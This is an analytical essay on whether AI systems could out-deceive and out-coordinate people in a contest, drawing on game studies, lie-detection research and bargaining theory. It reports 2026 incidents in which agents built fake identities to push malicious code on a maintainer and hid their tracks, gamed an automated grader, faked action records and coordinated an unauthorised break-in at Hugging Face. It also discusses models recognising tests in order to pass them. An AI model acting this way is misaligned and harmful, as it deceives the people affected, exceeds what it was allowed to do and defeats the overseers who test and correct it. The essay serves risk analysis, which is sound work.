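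The researchers then ran 24 games in which people took two to four of the seven seats and Cicero played the rest. The people knew they were facing a program. They recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see which plans changed after a conversation. The players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages from others they suspected.

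Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. That is less impressive than it sounds, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. But Cicero also usually held more territory than people who played the same country. Its communication was worse than theirs:

| When dealing with human players | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion attempts that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |
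| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient suspected of being lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

The figures for broken commitments are not very reliable, since the researchers' software flagged about half of the cases by mistake. The persuasion figures are more reliable. People may have resisted Cicero partly because they could often tell which players were programs, and they felt freer to lie to it. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of about 5,150), compared with about 2% of their messages to each other (45 of about 2,280).

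They were very bad at spotting lies from other people. Only five of the 162 messages they suspected were among the 45 real lies.

Cicero's language skills were far below those of current chatbots, so its weakness at persuasion is little evidence about AI systems in 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that a player can win a game about alliances through better tactics, without being the better liar. It is doubtful that this would carry over to a contest between people and AI systems, because Diplomacy gives players roughly balanced positions, whereas AI systems would start with much less than people have.

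### Games with hidden roles

Newer research mostly uses party games in which some players have a secret role. In Mafia, a minority secretly kills one player each night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 games played by people, which other researchers had recorded. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts with the roles removed and named two suspects in each. It identified at least one of the two mafia members in 52% of the AI games and 59% of the human games, and both members in 8% of the AI games and 13% of the human games. The paper concludes that language models are better than people at this kind of deception.

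This is weak evidence that the AI systems were the better deceivers. The human games had slightly fewer players, so a random guess would have found at least one liar in 40% of them, compared with 38% of the AI games. The judge therefore beat chance by about 18 points on the human games and 14 on the AI games. With only 111 AI transcripts and 87 human ones, the gap could easily be luck, and many of those transcripts were the same game cut off on different days. On the fourth day the result reversed, with the judge succeeding on 78% of the AI transcripts and 62.5% of the human ones, but there were only nine AI transcripts and eight human ones for that day.

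The judge was also comparing AI messages of about 110 words with human messages of six. A bigger problem is that the liars in the AI games were hiding among copies of the same model, so they naturally sounded like the other players. The AI liars never had to fool a person, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the study came out.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied what AI models say when they deceive. It covered 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors try to kill their crewmates without being caught. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. Another model classified 91.2% of their deceptive statements as equivocation, such as saying they had been near a room but hadn't really seen anything, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. The impostors became more evasive as the group voted out more players,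 but no type of deception predicted who won.

One possible reason is that vague answers protect a liar without winning anyone over. Another is that the impostors could win by killing, whatever they said in meetings. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the game in which AI agents moved around a three-dimensional world. Deceptive actions contributed more to the impostors' victories than deceptive talk did. The clearest difference between winning and losing models was how much they imitated ordinary crewmates, for example by pretending to do the assigned jobs.

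In a contest, this kind of deception is more worrying than clever conversation, because an AI system that does its normal work well gives a suspicious supervisor nothing to question. But the impostors in that study depended on a map showing where everyone was. When the researchers limited them to what they could see from their own position, the impostors killed nobody in ten games.

### Willingness to deceive

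These games give the impostors a role that requires deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) reports preliminary results from 38 models, in which every model family lied when lying helped it reach its goal. A more recent experiment gave nobody a deceptive role.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent alone in its room. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room. It could get the top score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and arranging to have a food room to itself.

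Eight models from 2026 took turns as the informed agent and behaved deceptively in 73% of the games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, which accounts for much of Grok's score. But Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games, which most people would call deception.

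Then the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But outright false statements rose from one game to 42, and nearly all were denials of having the information. Grok 4.6 made 28 of them.

So knowing that there is a secret and asking about it may help people a great deal, although the remaining liars then lie more directly. The players may also have treated the exercise as a game in which bluffing is normal. The experiment measures how willing models are to deceive other AI agents, not how well they would deceive people.

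People can also alter AI systems to make them more honest, a defence they lack against human liars. In a slightly different version of the experiment, Casey and colleagues used a model that anyone can download, and it deceived in 86% of games. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty reduced this to zero, and training it for honesty reduced it to 6%. A developer would need a reason to suspect a model before making much use of these methods, and it's unclear how well they would work on a system that was trying to hide its aims.

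### How well people detect lies

People are poor at detecting lies even when the liar is human. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged statements without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

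This would be a bad basis for guarding anything. Suppose a supervisor with average ability hears 1,000 statements, of which ten are lies:

lies caught = 0.47 × 10 ≈ 5

false alarms = 0.39 × 990 ≈ 386

A supervisor who raised 386 false alarms to catch five lies would soon stop raising alarms.

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with AI liars. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime. One copy was allowed to lie and the other had to tell the truth. After asking each copy at most four questions, the visitor had to decide which one to shut off. Visitors chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 games, with a margin of error of about five points. Asking more questions didn't help. Visitors who directly accused one of the copies were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, perhaps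 because the accusers had already made up their minds.

The transcripts contained better clues than the visitors used. The lying copy put questions back to the visitor three times as often as the truthful copy did, and it hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful copy. A simple statistical program that counted such features identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Picking the copy that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

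This supports Barak and Edelman's view that the relevant defenders are people using software. But the program learned from games in which the researchers knew who was lying, and defenders may have few such examples from a real contest. An AI system that knew which habits gave it away could try to drop them. The result is at best a rough guide to how a professional would do against a newer model, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the visitors were untrained and had little at stake.

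For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked people about a lie they had discovered outside an experiment. The respondents had usually learned of it later, from physical evidence, other people or a confession, and seldom from how the liar behaved at the time. Neither the judges in Bond and DePaulo's experiments nor the festival visitors had these sources of information. People may therefore be much harder to deceive about something they can check.

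### The software maintainer

A case from July 2026 is the closest thing to a real contest of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

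Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

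The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files directly to people, and one recipient who suspected a trap opened the code in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. This may have pushed the agents towards other methods, but some acted this way even with correct instructions. AISI declined interview requests for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so most of what the public knows comes from AISI's own account. AISI plans to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, carry out an independent review.

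The maintainer's success is encouraging because the deceiver was determined and the maintainer had no warning. But the maintainer had several advantages that the festival visitors lacked. The maintainer could read the code, whoever had sent it. Software projects also expect bad contributions from strangers and lose very little by refusing one. This case fits well with Henrich's suggestion that people protect themselves by watching what speakers do as well as what they say.

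Human deceivers have done better at the same task. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a small compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow, and he eventually shared control with Jia Tan. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door. A Microsoft engineer discovered it within weeks, after noticing that logins on his machine took about half a second too long.

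The AISI agent's efforts lasted at most a few days and failed, while Jia Tan's lasted more than two years and nearly succeeded. Jia Tan relied more on patience than eloquence, first earning the maintainer's trust with honest work. An agent that ran for years could do the same on hundreds of projects at once. Those projects' defenders could still examine the code, as the engineer did, but they would have to keep checking it even once they trusted the contributor.

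### People deceiving AI systems

AI systems can also be easy to fool, sometimes even at tasks they do far better than any person. In the clearest example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than the best humans (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacking program won over 97% of its games against KataGo, though it played so oddly that human amateurs could beat it.

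Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save them. People could also learn the strategy. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during the games.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on positions that contained the trick, putting it through repeated rounds of practice against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the original attack, but new attacking programs beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

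This counts as deception only in a loose sense, since the attacker tells no lies and exploits the program's own misjudgment. It is still useful to people in a contest because it shows that a program can be very strong on average and still make a blunder that an amateur can provoke at will. Every copy of a program also has the same weakness, whereas a trick that fools one human guard may not work on the next.

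Finding the weakness took a very large number of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo. People could test an AI system the same way if they had its files and did it before the contest began. An AI system could not practise on an exact copy of a particular engineer, although it might learn a good deal from talking to millions of other people.

A more ordinary weakness of language models is that people can talk them into things. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, working with the company Andon Labs, let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers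 were staff, Claude agreed and said it would stop offering discounts, but it started again within days. The shop lost money over the month.

A second round later that year used newer versions of Claude, gave the shopkeeper better records and tools, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped far more than the second AI agent it had appointed to manage the shop, which often approved the same kinds of favours. Staff could still talk the system into mistakes, and one nearly got it to sign a kind of onion contract that American law forbids. When The Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters used forged documents and a lot of argument to get most of the stock for free, including a games console, and the shop there lost more than $1,000.

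These AI shopkeepers were outnumbered by customers who enjoyed tricking them, and their developer had trained them to be helpful, which made it harder for them to refuse discounts. A system pursuing its own aims might be less obliging. Cicero, which was designed only to win, took up 8.6% of people's suggestions, while people took up 21.1% of each other's. The models in the shops are also more than a year old, and newer ones are probably harder to fool in these ways.

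The difficulty of verifying information may last longer. The shopkeeper received information only as text, and it could not look at the person who had sent a document or phone the office that had supposedly issued it. AI systems with more tools can check more, but people would still control many of the sources they checked. The defenders could exploit this, but they would also need to be careful, because an AI system guarding something for them could be deceived by a forged instruction from the other side.

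### Tests that models may recognise

For people guarding against AI systems, the most useful deception is a convincing test. An operator can give a system a chance to steal fake money or hide a planted mistake, and watch what it does. This works only if the system can't tell that it is being tested.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected about 1,000 transcripts from tests and from real use and asked models to sort them. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The models did well above chance, but the human comparison group did better, scoring 92%. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

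Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In four other incidents from 2026 that Anthropic examined, its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the people running the tests had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. Although the agent in the maintainer case covered its tracks, AISI can't yet say when it understood that its actions were real or how far it thought the whole situation was fictional. If it believed that it was in an exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to people it knew to be real.

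The same doubt affects the results on deception in games. Casey and colleagues expect models that suspect a test to behave better than usual, so the true rate of deception would be higher than the one they measured. They also point out that a model that thinks it is only playing may care less about the consequences, which would make the true rate lower. It is hard to know which effect is larger without a test that the models believe is real.

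Such tests don't have to fool a system every time. Suppose a system wants to steal whenever it gets a real chance, and recognises 95% of tests. If it goes through 50 tests and each is an independent chance to slip, the chance that it never gives itself away is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence favours the people. If all the tests share a telltale feature, such as company names that don't exist, a system that notices it once may recognise them all. Realistic tests also require more work as agents take on longer jobs, because the testers have to invent weeks of plausible emails, files and colleagues. They can save some of that work by copying records of real jobs and changing only the part that offers the temptation.

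A patient system could pass all these tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor's trials in minor jobs, by behaving well whenever it was unsure whether an opportunity was real. But it would then have to let most real opportunities go by, so the tests would protect people for as long as it stayed unsure.

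## Whether AI systems would coordinate better than the people opposing them

Karnofsky's argument depends on very large numbers of AI systems acting together against people. The people opposing them would also have to act together, and many of those people work for companies and governments that are racing each other to build the best AI. There was little evidence about how well AI systems coordinate until July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other and organised themselves.

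### Why copies might act alike

Copies of a model have had the same training, so they tend to draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. They can also send each other long messages in seconds, though they may not even need to communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can often coordinate silently when one option stands out to everyone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein mentions a game in which players win a prize if they all guess the same number, and they tend to guess 1. Copies ought to be good at such games, because whatever stands out to one should stand out to the others.

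An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plan needs at least 60 of 100 agents, and each agent has a 50% chance of joining. If each decides independently, the chance that enough of them join is:

P(60 or more) = [C(100,60) + C(100,61) + … + C(100,100)] ÷ 2^100 ≈ 0.028, or about 3%

Here C(100,60) is the number of ways to pick 60 agents out of 100. If all 100 agents make the same choice, the plan succeeds 50% of the time, although an average of 50 agents join in both cases.

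The agents don't have to be identical for this to work. Suppose half of all training runs produce agents that each have a 70% chance of joining, and the other half produce agents that each have a 30% chance. The plan then succeeds about 49% of the time.

But linked choices help only when a plan needs a large share of the agents. If 40 agents were enough, independent agents would succeed about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for agents that all chose alike.

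Copies that always make the same choice also help the people testing them. One convincing test of a single copy would reveal what all 100 would do, whereas testing one of 100 independent agents gives no information about the other 99. But if the tested copy recognises the test and behaves well, people may wrongly trust all 100 copies.

Copies of an AI system might not act alike. Their users give them different instructions, so one copy may be guarding a server that another is trying to enter. The copies normally have no memory of each other's work. A copy that gets a message from another may also have no way to check who sent it, or whether the sender will keep its promises.

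### Teams of agents at work

Developers often assign several agents to one job, and in 2025 the results were poor. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of such teams, built with seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Of these failures, 32.3% arose between the agents, for example when one of them restarted a conversation and lost the progress already made. The rest came from the team's design or from poor checking of the results. On popular tests, a team often did barely better than a single agent.

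The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have some of the same problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to estimate probabilities together. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the team gave a confident answer based on evidence nobody had checked. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that such failures resemble those of human teams but can be more common among AI agents.

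Giving in to the group leads to bad forecasts, but it could make a conspiracy more stable, because an agent with doubts would be less likely to leave or report the others.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds further failures that arise only when agents have separate employers and private information. For instance, an agent may keep a secret out of loyalty to its employer and ruin the joint task for another agent's employer. But some common failures of shared teams, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records.

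These studies are a limited guide to a contest. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, looked only at conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't measure how often agents communicate well. In most of this research, people also choose the team and assign the roles, whereas agents working against people would have to find each other and divide up the work themselves.

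### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did both. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators included Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

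On 7 July OpenAI began launching at least tens of thousands of agents to attempt hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called highly persistent. On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise found that others were using the same internal software store and left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

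Agents in earlier runs had built a similar message board, which OpenAI wiped on 6 July after heavy use of the software store caused an outage. The new agents had no information about the old board, yet within a day they started using the store to communicate. This supports the idea that copies can coordinate without remembering each other, because many of them come up with the same method.

The agents had similar ideas about how to organise the board. One agent set up a personal mailbox and received no messages. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and this time others copied it. Agents also often understood messages that seemed far too short for a newcomer to understand. METR suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

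The agents were all trying to trick the automated grader into passing them. One agent, which had a large budget left, became a manager and sent hundreds of assignments to others. During its active periods it accounted for roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through others. The agents developed rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender.

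Some agents also risked their own chance of passing by running experiments whose results might help the rest of the group. The manager appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and talk them into volunteering, sometimes by putting considerable pressure on them.

By 11 July the group was looking for information about the grader on Hugging Face. When one agent found a way into the company's systems that morning, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. METR reports that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused, calling the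 activity malicious.

A joining rate above 90% is very high, but we can't tell from it how much of the agreement came from the agents' similarity and how much from reading the same messages. The 533 were also a selected group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and those that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible exercises. Without that shared problem, far fewer might have had a reason to cooperate.

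The agents also coordinated badly at times. They ignored holds and overwrote each other's work. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. Another accepted a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents' biggest mistake was one they shared, and it shows that a large group that thinks alike can spend days on a problem that doesn't exist. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, but they thought this wasn't enough because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. According to METR, no such check existed, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An agent was shut down after it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

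At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, but does not know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

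METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, but METR says that none of what was removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR also had difficulty telling how much coordination helped the agents in the transcripts and how much it distracted them, although a lone agent could not have run some of the experiments.

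One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair as a description of the agents' coordination. They were trying to pass a test and, as far as METR could see, to fool an automated grader, not people. But in about three days, a single request for help led them to form a large organisation with managers, recruiters and rules. Karnofsky's assumption that copies could coordinate is therefore much more plausible than when he made it. His other assumption, that AI systems from competing developers would join forces, remains untested, because all these agents belonged to OpenAI.

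### Competing companies and governments

People already have much of what the agents had to invent, including contracts, managers and signatures that others can check. They also have courts and police to punish those who break agreements. Companies can cooperate quickly when they face the same intruder. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own systems and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them removed from a customer's machine they had been using.

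Companies have a harder time agreeing to hold back their own AI systems. One company can lock out an intruder without waiting for its rivals, but a pause in building more capable systems achieves little unless almost every leading developer joins. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may fall behind.

The pauses of summer 2026 were partial and temporary. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each pause applied only to the company that chose it. A pause may also achieve little if the underlying problem remains. OpenAI had suspended some tests to repair the software store and resumed them on 7 July, and the new board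 appeared the next day.

In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press's headline called it an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty. Still, auditors could help with one of the main obstacles to a joint pause, which is that companies can't see whether their competitors are keeping to it.

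Governments have a similar problem, without a court above them. The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

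The channel needs much work before it could help in an emergency. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, as happened at Hugging Face. Reporting such incidents would be useful because agents can cross borders far more easily than investigators can. But each government might hesitate to report an incident that revealed what its best systems could do.

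The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the United States and China to agree on broader rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. That gives neither side much reason to slow down. He suggested that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

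Little had changed by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead.

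By late 2026 people had shown that they could respond together to an attack under way and agree to talk about the next one. They had not agreed to limit how capable their AI systems become, which is harder and would matter most before a contest began. An attack that clearly threatened every country might make governments more willing to cooperate, but a gradual or well-hidden one might not.

### AI systems on both sides

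A contest might have people and AI systems on both sides. Some people might help the AI systems, and companies would surely use AI systems of their own for defence. Karnofsky and Barak disagree mainly about whether the companies' systems would stay loyal.

The investigation at OpenAI was a small example of the problem. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for evidence of tampering, although OpenAI had been running that model, among others, when the incident began. It found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record of their actions, but it missed several others. METR attributes the misses mainly to the complexity of the faking. But if copies did protect each other, an investigator would find it hard to tell whether a miss was deliberate or a mistake. Having another developer's model read the transcripts as well would reduce that risk.

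Goldstein makes a similar proposal on a larger scale, suggesting that people build AI systems with many different designs and very different ways of thinking, so that the systems would find it harder to act together. He uses Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. In the example of the 100 agents, this variety would lower the plan's chance of success from 50% back towards 3%.

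But variety makes smaller attacks more likely. Suppose that each design has an independent 10% chance of turning against people. With a single design, the chance of any attack is 10%. With ten designs, it is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%

Those attacks would usually involve only one or two of the ten designs, leaving the rest available for defence. Variety is therefore a good policy if people fear a united takeover more than a series of local attacks, and if no single design could win alone. But it requires people to test ten designs instead of one.

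Goldstein thinks AI systems could fight people without having a government. They could begin with small joint actions, such as a strike at a company that used AI workers, and then pool resources for research that benefited them all. Later they might vote on decisions online, pay for common protection and punish members that broke the rules. Even poorly coordinated systems might fight something like a guerrilla war. The Hugging Face agents had already pooled resources for research, though they used machines that belonged to OpenAI and other companies, and had no money or territory of their own.

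To make such a movement less likely, he suggests giving AI systems some political and legal rights within existing countries, so that each identifies with its own state rather than with other AI systems. Nobody knows whether an AI system's loyalties would work this way. The agents readily helped strangers they regarded as peers, which suggests that a sense of common identity can form quickly, but also that a common problem may matter more than the identity their developer intended.

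### Why bargains might fail

Even if AI systems and people wanted different things, they would not have to fight, because war destroys resources they could otherwise share. Goldstein applies a standard theory of war, the bargaining model, to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He excludes vastly stronger systems, since they would have little reason to bargain.

Suppose the two sides are contesting everything there is, each has a 50% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20% of it. Fighting is then worth this much to each side:

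0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%

Any deal that gives each side between 40% and 60% is better for both than war. Goldstein gives three reasons they might still fail to make or keep such a deal.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% from fighting. Together they want 112%, so no division satisfies both. Such disagreements seem likely, because there has never been a war of this kind and test scores can't be converted into chances of victory. Goldstein also expects many people to see no need for a bargain because they assume AI systems will always obey.

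A change in the balance of power may also make promises unreliable. Suppose people and AI systems divide 100 points in each of two periods. People would have a 60% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second. A war in the first period would destroy a fifth of the points from both periods and give the winner the rest, so people would get 0.6 × 0.8 × 200 = 96 points on average by fighting then. If both sides keep the peace and divide each period's points according to their strength at the time, people get 60 + 20 = 80. The AI systems would promise people more in the second period to avoid a war, but nothing would make them keep the promise once they were stronger, so people might attack first. Knowing this, the AI systems might attack before people do.

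Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI system that agrees to an off switch gives up much of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement, and people lose some of their own power to enforce it if they let the system improve itself. Goldstein thinks the best way to reduce this danger is to limit how fast AI systems become more capable. That again depends on rival companies and governments agreeing with one another.

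His third reason is about keeping a war limited once it has started. He represents the choice as a game, with these payoffs for one side:

| Own choice | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Holding back is therefore better only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

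Human enemies have sometimes built such trust around obvious limits, such as a coastline, a ban on poison gas or the safety of civilians. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein considers giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so both sides would have a border to respect. That might help limit a war, but it would also give AI systems a safe base and a reason to form a government, which his other proposals try to prevent.

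People can test an AI model in ways they can't test a foreign government. They can run it thousands of times, read much of its written reasoning, and see how often it keeps small promises. Because copies of a model tend to make similar choices, a good record would be evidence about all of them. But a patient deceiver could build the same record, and people couldn't use it to predict how a successor model with different aims would behave.

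Distrust could also make it harder for AI systems to recruit people. Helpers who had been promised good treatment after a takeover could do nothing if the AI systems then broke their word. Someone who understood this would refuse to help or demand payment in advance. An AI system with money could pay in advance, so distrust would probably discourage people who wanted a secure place after the takeover more than people who wanted cash.

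## How long AI systems would need human hands

AI systems can write programs and send emails themselves, but people do almost all the physical work that keeps them running. If that remained true for fifty years, AI systems that wiped out humanity in that time would also cause their own shutdown. AI systems whose goal was only to rule would have an easier task, because they could leave people in their jobs.

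### What keeps the machines running

Electricity is the most urgent need. Computers stop at once without it, and a data centre's batteries and generators can keep them running only until the fuel runs out. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that cooling a large one can take millions of gallons of water a day. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that for every watt that reaches the computers, the average data centre uses another 0.52 watts, mostly for cooling, and that power problems are the most common cause of significant outages. The power supply depends on people to run the plants, deliver fuel and mend the lines after storms.

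Computer parts also break often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. With 100,000 GPUs, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes.

AI systems are less fragile than this suggests. In ordinary training, one failure stops every chip. Restarting took up to 10 minutes out of every 18, so the chips did useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's engineers raised that share to 80% by letting the healthy groups of chips continue while the broken group restarted. Finished models are even less vulnerable to failures because their copies can run on separate groups of machines.

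Software can also work around many faults by moving a job to a spare machine. At one cluster described in *SIGMA* (2025), the share of hardware failures resolved without human help rose from 43% in March to 98% in July. But the broken machines still needed repair, and the main delay was waiting for outside technicians. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures.

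A rough calculation shows how long the machines might last if nobody repaired them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. Suppose that this share of the working machines broke for good each month and the electricity stayed on. After a year, the share still working would be:

0.98^12 ≈ 78%, or 0.95^12 ≈ 54%

After five years it would be between 5% and 30%. The decline could be much slower in practice, because technicians fix many faults just by taking a part out and reconnecting it. A few robots that could do this, and take parts from dead machines, would keep a data centre running longer.

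Google already divides repair work between software and people. Each of its AI machines has over 100 replaceable parts. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads a machine's test results, works out which part is faulty and tells a technician what to do. The technician follows the instructions and the machine goes back for testing. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over. The model reduced downtime by 18.3% for GPUs and 16.1% for Google's own chips.

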